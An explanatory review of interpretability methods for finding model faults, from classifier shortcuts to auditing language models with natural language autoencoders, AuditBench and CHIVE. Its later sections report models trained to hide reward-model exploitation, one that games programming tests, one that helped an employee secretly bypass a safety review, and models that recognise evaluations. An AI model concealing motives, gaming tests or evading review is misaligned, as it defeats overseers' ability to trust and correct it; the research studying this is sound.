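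A less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used this pattern to decide who could stay at home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed hospital care.

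The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, and they knew several ways to correct this. They still chose logistic regression because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could read the weight on asthma and change it.

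The model correctly predicted what happens to asthmatics under the usual treatment, so the fault was that it didn't suit its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model suits a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. Testing it on other patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care. Removing the asthma rule would probably have lowered the measured accuracy. Someone had to read the rule and know both the medicine and the model's intended use to see the fault.

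Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is nearly as accurate as the best opaque ones on many tasks but still readable:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the predicted risk, each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and g converts the predicted probability into a score equal to the sum of these terms. On data from 14,199 patients with 46 features, the model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest, an opaque method. The model learned the asthma pattern again, but a doctor could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. The original project had missed both of these patterns.

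We cannot complete the last step of the cycle for this repair, because nobody has data on what happens to asthmatics whom a hospital sends home, and collecting it would be unethical. The new value for asthma therefore rests on medical judgement. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not be enough either, because wheezing is among the other features and a new model could use it to identify many of the same patients.

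### Newsgroups and huskies

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a real case similar to the X-ray example. A classifier trained to distinguish posts in an atheist newsgroup from posts in a Christian one scored 94.0% on posts from the same newsgroups but 57.3% on websites about the same two subjects, because it relied on features such as email headers and the names of frequent posters. A version trained on cleaned data scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. As with the X-rays, the worse model scored higher on the usual test, although here the repair was only partial.

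The researchers then asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each saw ten posts, with the ten words that had mattered most to each prediction, and marked words that the classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained the classifier separately for each person, without the words that person had marked. They showed each new version to five more people and repeated this once more, which produced 250 classifiers. On average, these did much better on the websites, which none of the workers had seen. The three rounds took about 11 minutes of human work per classifier.

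This is good evidence that the whole cycle can work. The experiment had no comparison group that deleted words without seeing explanations, but the paper cites an earlier study in which people looked at many of a classifier's mistakes on this data without noticing the problem.

The same paper introduced a classifier that told wolves from huskies based on snow in the background. The researchers gave it this flaw deliberately, though people often cite it as an accident. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. Some of this change may have come from seeing the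 same pictures twice, since the study had no comparison group that saw them again without explanations.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended signals from the people around it. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for wrong reasons. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a model by accident when working with a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. They compared two classifiers that both did well on the set. When a deep neural network recognised a horse, its heat map highlighted the horse and rider. An older type of classifier's heat map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a previously unnoticed tag naming their source.

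The researchers then tested whether the older classifier relied on the tag. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, that classifier became much less confident, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Checking heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It computes a heat map for every picture in a class and groups similar maps, and a person then looks at the groups. The older classifier's heat maps for horses fell into four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

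SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network. The software had padded the edges of pictures to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was usually plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed the fault when they earlier looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Success stories like these don't show how often explanations fail to reveal a fault, but researchers can test for this by planting faults in models. In one such test in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a model on pictures with every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The model classified 97% of empty backgrounds as if the matching animal were there, and the attribution methods correctly highlighted the background.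 The methods were less useful for finding wrong labels. When the researchers swapped the labels of 10% of the training pictures, the heat maps for those pictures looked much the same as the maps from a model trained on the correct labels.

In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend each model. With three attribution methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on image backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the heat maps for the second model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. A shortcut often gives the right answer on familiar data, so checking the predictions would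 not catch the marker model at its own hospital.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) went further in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in pictures of dogs. To confirm that a model relied on the planted signal, they used a systematic version of the Ferrari test. They added the signal to images that the model had not assigned to the associated class and counted how many it then assigned to that class. Faulty models reassigned more than 85% of these images, while sound models reassigned less than 10%.

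Someone who knew about the tag could see it in the heat maps of images that contained it, but maps of images without the tag could not show it. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in sound models that ignored it, which would cause false alarms. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

The 2022 study then asked 200 people to rate, again from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. It warned some of them about possible spurious signals. One group saw SmoothGrad heat maps. Another saw results from TCAV, which measures how strongly the output responds to a concept, such as a tag, that someone defined in advance with example images. A third saw the training pictures that had most influenced each prediction, and a fourth saw predictions only. The table gives the median ratings.

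| | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model, although people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated it a point lower than the sound one. With a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model. The warning also lowered the median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 in the TCAV group and in the group without explanations.

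*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown spurious correlations, and concludes more optimistically that some may be effective. The results of Adebayo and colleagues are compatible with this. Even on images without the tag, three of their four attribution methods gave fairly different maps for the faulty and the sound model. But a developer who has only the faulty model cannot make that comparison.

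Several newer methods make it easier to notice a shortcut that nobody has already identified. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a model mistook a sheep for a cow because it had learned to associate sheep with a coloured patch, which was missing from this picture. An ordinary heat map could not show the missing patch. The researchers found the shortcut by tracing the prediction back to the most influential training pictures and mapping which parts of them had mattered.

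Other methods look for concepts that recur across many explanations. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, used this approach to show that a classifier relied on laughter to detect applause. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of its most important concepts was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These are signs that a doctor already suspected illness, so a model that relies on them may miss illness in patients whom nobody has examined yet.

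A person still has to recognise that a concept is spurious. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to mark suspect concepts for removal, but its instructions told them that the models had learned spurious correlations and gave wolves in snow as an example, a hint that real developers may not get. Some shortcuts are also invisible to people. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans even when people cannot see it. If a model uses sex as a shortcut, a heat map may highlight tissue that looks ordinary.

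### Penalising the wrong reasons

Once developers know which feature is spurious, they can train the model not to use it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ ( Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- The sum before λ₁ is for right answers. yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The sum is small when the model gives high probabilities to the correct classes.
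- The sum after λ₁ is for right reasons. Aₙⱼ is 1 if someone has marked feature j of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's log probabilities change when that feature changes slightly. Relying on marked features therefore increases the loss, and λ₁ sets by how much.
- The sum after λ₂ is a standard penalty on large weights θᵢ, which discourages needlessly complicated models.

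The X-ray example shows how the penalty works. Suppose one input is +1 if the marker is present and −1 if it is absent, and the marker model is a logistic regression that uses only this input. If it gives disease a probability of 0.95 when the marker is present and 0.05 when it is absent, its right-answers term averages 0.20 per X-ray. A model that uses the lungs, and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.88, averages 0.37, so ordinary training results in the marker model. But the marker model's squared derivative is about 7.0 per X-ray, while the lung model's is zero, so the lung model has the lower loss if λ₁ is above about 0.024.

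Developers usually choose a value like λ₁ by testing which gives the best accuracy on data held out from training. That fails here because the held-out X-rays have the same markers, so zero would seem to be the best value. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. In their test, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger value the model did no better than guessing.

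One test of the method used pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training pictures correctly, but only 55% of the test pictures. When the network was penalized for relying on the squares, its test accuracy was about 96%, as good as that of the same network trained and tested on pictures without squares.

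The method requires someone to mark the irrelevant features, though not in every example. In a simpler experiment with tiny coloured images, marking about 5% of the examples was enough. If nobody knows what to mark, developers can train a model, mark the features it relied on most, train another that avoids them, and repeat the process. An expert then chooses among the models. On the digits, the second model avoided the squares, but some later ones used them again.

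The penalty applies only to small changes around the training examples. A network could barely react when a marker fades slightly and still change its answer when the marker disappears, so developers still need to remove the marker and check whether the answer changes.

### Comparing the repairs

A simpler repair is to delete the spurious feature from the data and train again. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) reports that this worked nearly as well as training on clean data from the start. The researchers, though, used a mask marking the exact location of the spurious watermark in place of a person who had found it.

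Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five repair methods under harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used little data and very strong spurious correlations, as a hospital might have. Three of the methods came from explainability research:

- Counterfactual knowledge distillation creates altered versions of the training images that would change the model's answer, and adds them to the training data to break the link with the spurious feature.
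- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the spurious feature, and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the model for being sensitive to it, much as Ross and colleagues penalise marked inputs.

The other two methods, group DRO and deep feature reweighting, did not use explanations. Group DRO trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group of examples it handles worst, and deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer, on a small balanced set. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. Bender also led the work that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation in 2023, so a comparison by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

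All the methods except counterfactual knowledge distillation require knowing which examples contain the spurious feature. In the X-ray example, this means sorting the images into four groups by whether disease is present and whether the marker is present. Sorting by hand is often impractical, so Delzer and Bender also tried using SpRAy to form the groups. SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or some groups were very small.

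Small groups also make it hard to tell which repair worked. If a hospital sets aside 200 X-rays to choose between repaired models, the marker is misleading in only about ten of them. One more correct answer raises a model's score on that group by about ten percentage points, so a model can easily score best by chance.

### Faults inherited from a pretrained model

Many developers now build classifiers on top of a large pretrained model that turns each image into a list of numbers. If two images get similar numbers for a bad reason, every classifier built on that model can inherit the fault. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) looks for this fault in unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels for a particular task.

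Researchers used PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and their captions, to build a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive X-rays came from one online collection, and most of the negative ones came from an older archive. The detector's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It misclassified none of the X-rays from the archive, but it labelled 40% of the negative X-rays from the online collection as positive.

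An explanation of why PubMedCLIP treated two positive X-rays as similar pointed to text printed on both images. Developers could also have found the 40% error rate by comparing the sources, if they had recorded where each X-ray came from. The explanation didn't require that record, and it also suggested a cause.

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired a related fault in CLIP, a general-purpose model that also relied too much on text. The accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they added a logo to every picture. After they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy was 85.2% without logos and 85.0% with them. Unlike the imagined X-ray repair, this one did not reduce accuracy on the original pictures.

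They also studied a system that finds defects in factory products by comparing each image with images of defect-free ones. Explanations revealed that it relied partly on very fine detail in the background. Without this finding, there would have been little reason to test what happened when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths out such detail. In that test, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring the images slightly before feeding them to the system restored nearly all of its performance.

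### Tracing a fault back through data preparation

An explanation may identify the feature or training example behind a bad prediction, such as the final grade in the hiring example, without showing how that data came to be wrong. The error may have come from data preparation, the steps that clean, combine and convert raw data before training.

*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this. When a developer picks an odd prediction, the tool uses SHAP to find the most important features and other methods to find the training examples that most influenced the prediction. It then uses a record of the data preparation to trace these features and examples back to the operations that produced them. The developer can inspect the code, correct it and check the result. In the hiring model, the developer could trace the final grade back to the line of code that converted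 it. The tool has the same weaknesses as SHAP, since a misleading score would send the developer to the wrong column.

*PipeLens* (Hasan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests causes directly by changing the data preparation and measuring whether the results improve. In the paper's example, an online bookshop uses software to recognise when several sellers offer the same book. The software passed its tests on English books, but its performance dropped below the required level when a new seller listed books in other languages. Repairing it required adding a translation step, comparing authors as well as titles, and accepting looser matches.

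This requires a measure that gets worse when something is wrong, but not an explanation of the model. The bookshop had such a measure, but the first hospital in the X-ray example does not, because its measured accuracy stays at 95%. Its developers would need an explanation, or data from elsewhere, to know that the model needed repair.

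## Using explanations to trace unwanted behaviour in language models

A classifier picks from a few possible answers, so developers can count its mistakes and compare them with the features of the input. A language model can write almost anything, and its faults are often odd behaviours that nobody thought to test for. The cause may be a phrase in the prompt or a few bad examples among the billions of words in the training data. The model's written reasoning may omit the cause, as the experiments with hints showed, so developers also look for it in the model's activations.

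A common tool for tracing unwanted behaviour is the sparse autoencoder, which expresses an activation as a sum of features from a fixed list. One feature might respond to text about government regulation. People still have to work out what each feature stands for, and the list may not contain the concept they need.

### How natural language autoencoders work

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. The tool consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study:

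- The **activation verbaliser** receives an activation and writes a short text about it.
- The **activation reconstructor** receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.

Researchers don't know what an activation really represents, so they cannot mark the text right or wrong. But they can compare the rebuilt activation with the original. If the two are close, the text must have carried much of the information in the activation. Training therefore tries to make the reconstruction error as small as possible:

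L = E[ ‖h − AR(z)‖² ]

Here h is an activation from one chosen layer of the model, z is the text the verbaliser generates about it, and AR(z) is the activation the reconstructor builds from that text. ‖h − AR(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in h and AR(z), and E averages this sum over many activations and texts.

The size of the error depends on how much the activations vary in the first place, so the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

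FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always returning the average gave an error of 0.5, for example, and the trained reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Both models learn from this error. The reconstructor learns to predict the original activation from the text, and the verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning to produce texts that lead to better reconstructions.

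A fresh copy of a language model writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one before. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They show Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and ask it to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. They then train the verbaliser to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. The FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the autoencoders they evaluated.

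The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. To check the finished autoencoders for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the texts, changed the order of their points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

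The researchers also tested whether the texts describe anything that affects the model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written a word, the verbaliser's text mentioned "rabbit", the rhyme the model went on to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and altered related words to match. They rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. With a large enough change, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

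In this experiment the edited text contained the word "mouse", which might have made the model more likely to write it anywhere. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the instructions to the model included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbaliser's text and again added the difference to the model's activation. This produced odd numbers more often than a random change did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

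### A model that answered English prompts in Russian

Anthropic used the tool when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language although the whole prompt was in English. One prompt that led to a Russian answer mentioned vodka, which looked like an obvious trigger.

The verbaliser's texts instead described the user as a non-native speaker of English whose first language was Russian, even for words that came before "vodka". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

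They then counted mentions of languages in the texts from five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each conversation, the texts mentioned the right language long before the model wrote in it and hardly ever mentioned another foreign language. The mentions of Russian were therefore not just due to a tendency of the verbaliser.

The model seemed to be guessing the user's native language from faint cues, and the researchers asked what kind of training could have taught it to do so. Training data might, for example, pair a question translated from Russian into English with an answer still in Russian. A model trained on many such pairs, in several languages, will predict the answers better if it can tell from the English text which language the question came from. The researchers suspected that the fine-tuning data, the example conversations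 from a late stage of training, contained pairs like these, and they later found them.

This covers the explanation, the hypothesis and part of the test in the repair cycle for classifiers. The remaining steps are to correct or remove the faulty pairs, retrain the model and count how often it still switches languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report such a count. The evidence that the pairs caused the behaviour is that they match it closely and that the researchers predicted them before finding them.

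It is also unclear how much the tool contributed. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked each for its five best hypotheses. They did the same for three other behaviours that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had explained with the tool, and repeated each request ten times. Both models had finished training before the tool's publication, so they could not have read the answers. The table shows how many times out of ten the first guess matched the published cause and, in brackets, how many times any of the first three did.

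| Behaviour | Cause suggested by the tool | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in another language | Untranslated answers in the training data | 9 (10) | 3 (6) |
| Ignores a wrong result from a calculation tool | Had already worked out the answer while reading the question | 10 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | Chose the rhyme at the end of the first line | 2 (8) | 7 (10) |
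| Keeps giving a wrong answer that its own working contradicts | Had memorised the problem with a wrong answer | 10 (10) | 6 (10) |

A developer in the Russian case could have got the right idea by asking a chatbot, but would still have had to work out which of its several suggestions was right. The verbaliser's texts helped somewhat with this, because they were evidence against the vodka as the cause and for a persistent guess about the user. Karvonen and colleagues think that frontier models can usually produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, so they consider it important for tools to improve the ability to tell good hypotheses from bad ones.

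Other methods can help confirm a hypothesis. In the second case in the table, the researchers had rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model had computed 491 in advance and used that. An attribution graph, which estimates how strongly individual features affect a particular output, supported this account. The texts also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers did not conclude that the model had planned to deceive.

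### Searching for a hidden motive

In the Russian case, the developers knew what had gone wrong and wanted to know why. Sometimes developers have to look for faults they have not yet seen. To measure how well tools help with this search, researchers play auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden fault and another person or program tries to find it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Its makers first trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

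The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover the model's odd habits and establish in its report that the model had learned of them as documented errors of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the autoencoder but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without the autoencoder won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

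In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and ran the autoencoder on the answer. Some of the texts the autoencoder produced described adding chocolate as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected this habit to the model's others.

These results show that the tool can reveal something that conversation with the model rarely does, but they have several limitations. The autoencoder started as a copy of the faulty model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost at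 once, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

Audits that succeed 12% to 15% of the time are also hard to use. If each audit had a 13% chance of success and the audits were independent, 20 audits would have a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report. But about 17 of the 20 reports would be wrong, and the developers would need some other way to identify the correct ones.

### Models that recognise a test

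Developers also use the tool to check whether a safety test measures what they think it does. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a situation looks like a test. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A model's activations may represent the situation as a test even when its written reasoning does not mention this.

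To look for such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from each of the model's responses. They counted a response if the verbaliser's text for any of these tokens described the situation as an evaluation. In a test of whether Claude destroys files while programming, Anthropic found such descriptions in 16% of responses, although the model never mentioned a test. The figure was 26% for a popular programming benchmark and under 1% for conversations with real users.

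The true figures are unknown, so the researchers checked whether the measurements changed in the expected direction. The tool reported fewer signs of a test when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, though several of the differences were too small to separate from chance. It also reported more signs when they altered the activations to strengthen the model's representation of being tested, and fewer when they weakened it.

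The percentages mean little, because they depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. On one test, the tool found signs less often than they appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because the sample missed the relevant sentences. Reading every token would have taken too much computation, since the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to process a whole conversation of more than about 10,000 tokens.

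### False statements in the explanations

The verbaliser's output often contains fabricated details. In the rhyme experiment, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. When the model processed a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's output named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Such errors are less common in statements about a text's general theme. For the Opus 4.6 autoencoder, about 64% of these statements were true, but only 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a statement was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the explanations for neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the explanations for recurring themes and check important findings with other methods. The counts from the five language-switching conversations fit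 this approach because they relied on one recurring theme.

These error rates apply to statements about the input, which anyone can compare with the original. Developers are most interested in statements about what the model is doing with the input, such as "the model suspects a test". Nobody can check those in the same way, and their error rate might be higher or lower.

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee true statements either. Other researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder in the usual way. For a second, they changed the warm start, telling Claude that every statement in its guesses had to be false. Both then went through the same reinforcement learning.

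| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True statements after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| True statements at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as the first, although more than 99% of its statements were false. Reinforcement learning raised the first autoencoder's fraction of variance explained (FVE) but made its statements less accurate.

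There are at least two possible reasons. Claude's false guesses still tended to quote the last words of the snippet correctly, and these words may carry most of the information needed for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of each guess reached an FVE of 0.67. The false statements may also have varied systematically with the text, which would have let the reconstructor learn what each kind stood for.

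Training does remove statements that carry no information. In another run, the researchers ended each of Claude's guesses with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbaliser copied this at first, but stopped within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. The sentence could not help the reconstructor because it was the same for every activation. A false statement can still help if it changes with the activation.

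The experiment used an older model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents for that model, so the figures may not apply to larger autoencoders. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate statements than either autoencoder in the experiment, despite its lower FVE of about 0.61. This is another reason not to judge the accuracy of an autoencoder's statements by its FVE.

### AuditBench

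The auditing game involved a single faulty model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 models for comparing tools more systematically. Each is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

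Sheshadri and colleagues taught language models 14 behaviours, each in two ways, either with conversations that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, which produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Before this second step, they could get the models taught with documents to admit to their behaviour in about 51% of attempts. The more effective method reduced this to about 2%.

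An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 configurations. In the baseline configuration it could only chat with the model, and in each of the others it also had one extra tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, which succeeded if any guess was right. The table shows the share of successful investigations for some of the configurations.

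| Tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and many varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many messages that the model writes in the role of the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and many answers with the first words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The paper's accompanying blog post gives the baseline as about 37%. The three best tools use only prompts and outputs. In each, a second language model writes a varied set of prompts, runs them all and gives the agent the results. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

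Tools that read or change a model's activations helped the agent with some models. For models taught with documents and given the weaker training against admissions, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

Tools that read a model's activations clearly helped in some cases. On one model that argues against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features about regulation and government, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that used only prompts and outputs.

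Tools that produced good evidence when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone often failed to help the agent, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap. They found three reasons for it:

- **The agent did not use the tool enough.** In two thirds of the investigations where it could have asked the model to continue a passage, it never did.
- **The tool produced false leads.** The change meant to make models more honest often led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating these.
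- **The agent did not see what the evidence meant.** One model cheats on programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features about programming competitions, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

Users of heat maps can likewise see the right area highlighted and still miss an unknown shortcut.

Sheshadri and colleagues do not treat these results as conclusive for any tool. All the main results come from one base model, and better ways of presenting a tool's output might have improved its score. More capable agents might also make better use of the same evidence. Training a model narrowly on a single behaviour may leave traces that are easier to find than those of faults from ordinary training, so the benchmark could make some tools look better than they are. The benchmark did not include natural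 language autoencoders.

### CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviours that models already had, rather than planting faults in them. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and picks out unexpected responses. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways and records how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain code with a function that produces random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range but did not match what the code did. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses. In a more worrying case, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review. CHIVE traced this to a line in the model's instructions that told it to be direct,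 honest and bold.

The three tools that failed to help the predictor were an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It could consult one of the tools up to five times.

On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, consulting a tool changed the predictor's AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar for a second model under study and for predictors from OpenAI and Google. Another Claude model searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

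The predictor did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, the autoencoder's text described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max", which helped the predictor to see that the names caused the behaviour. In other cases, the tools missed the cause or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the predictor could already see in the conversation, but hardly ever connected them. The autoencoder's text stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

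This may explain why the same kinds of tools do well in auditing games. When a model has a planted fault, its activations often contain a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as reward models when the topic is a recipe, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing stands out.

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's results to train models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. The models became much better at this, even on questions with planted hints, which were not part of their training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour equally well. The training apparently taught general facts about the first model's behaviour without giving that model any special insight into its own workings.

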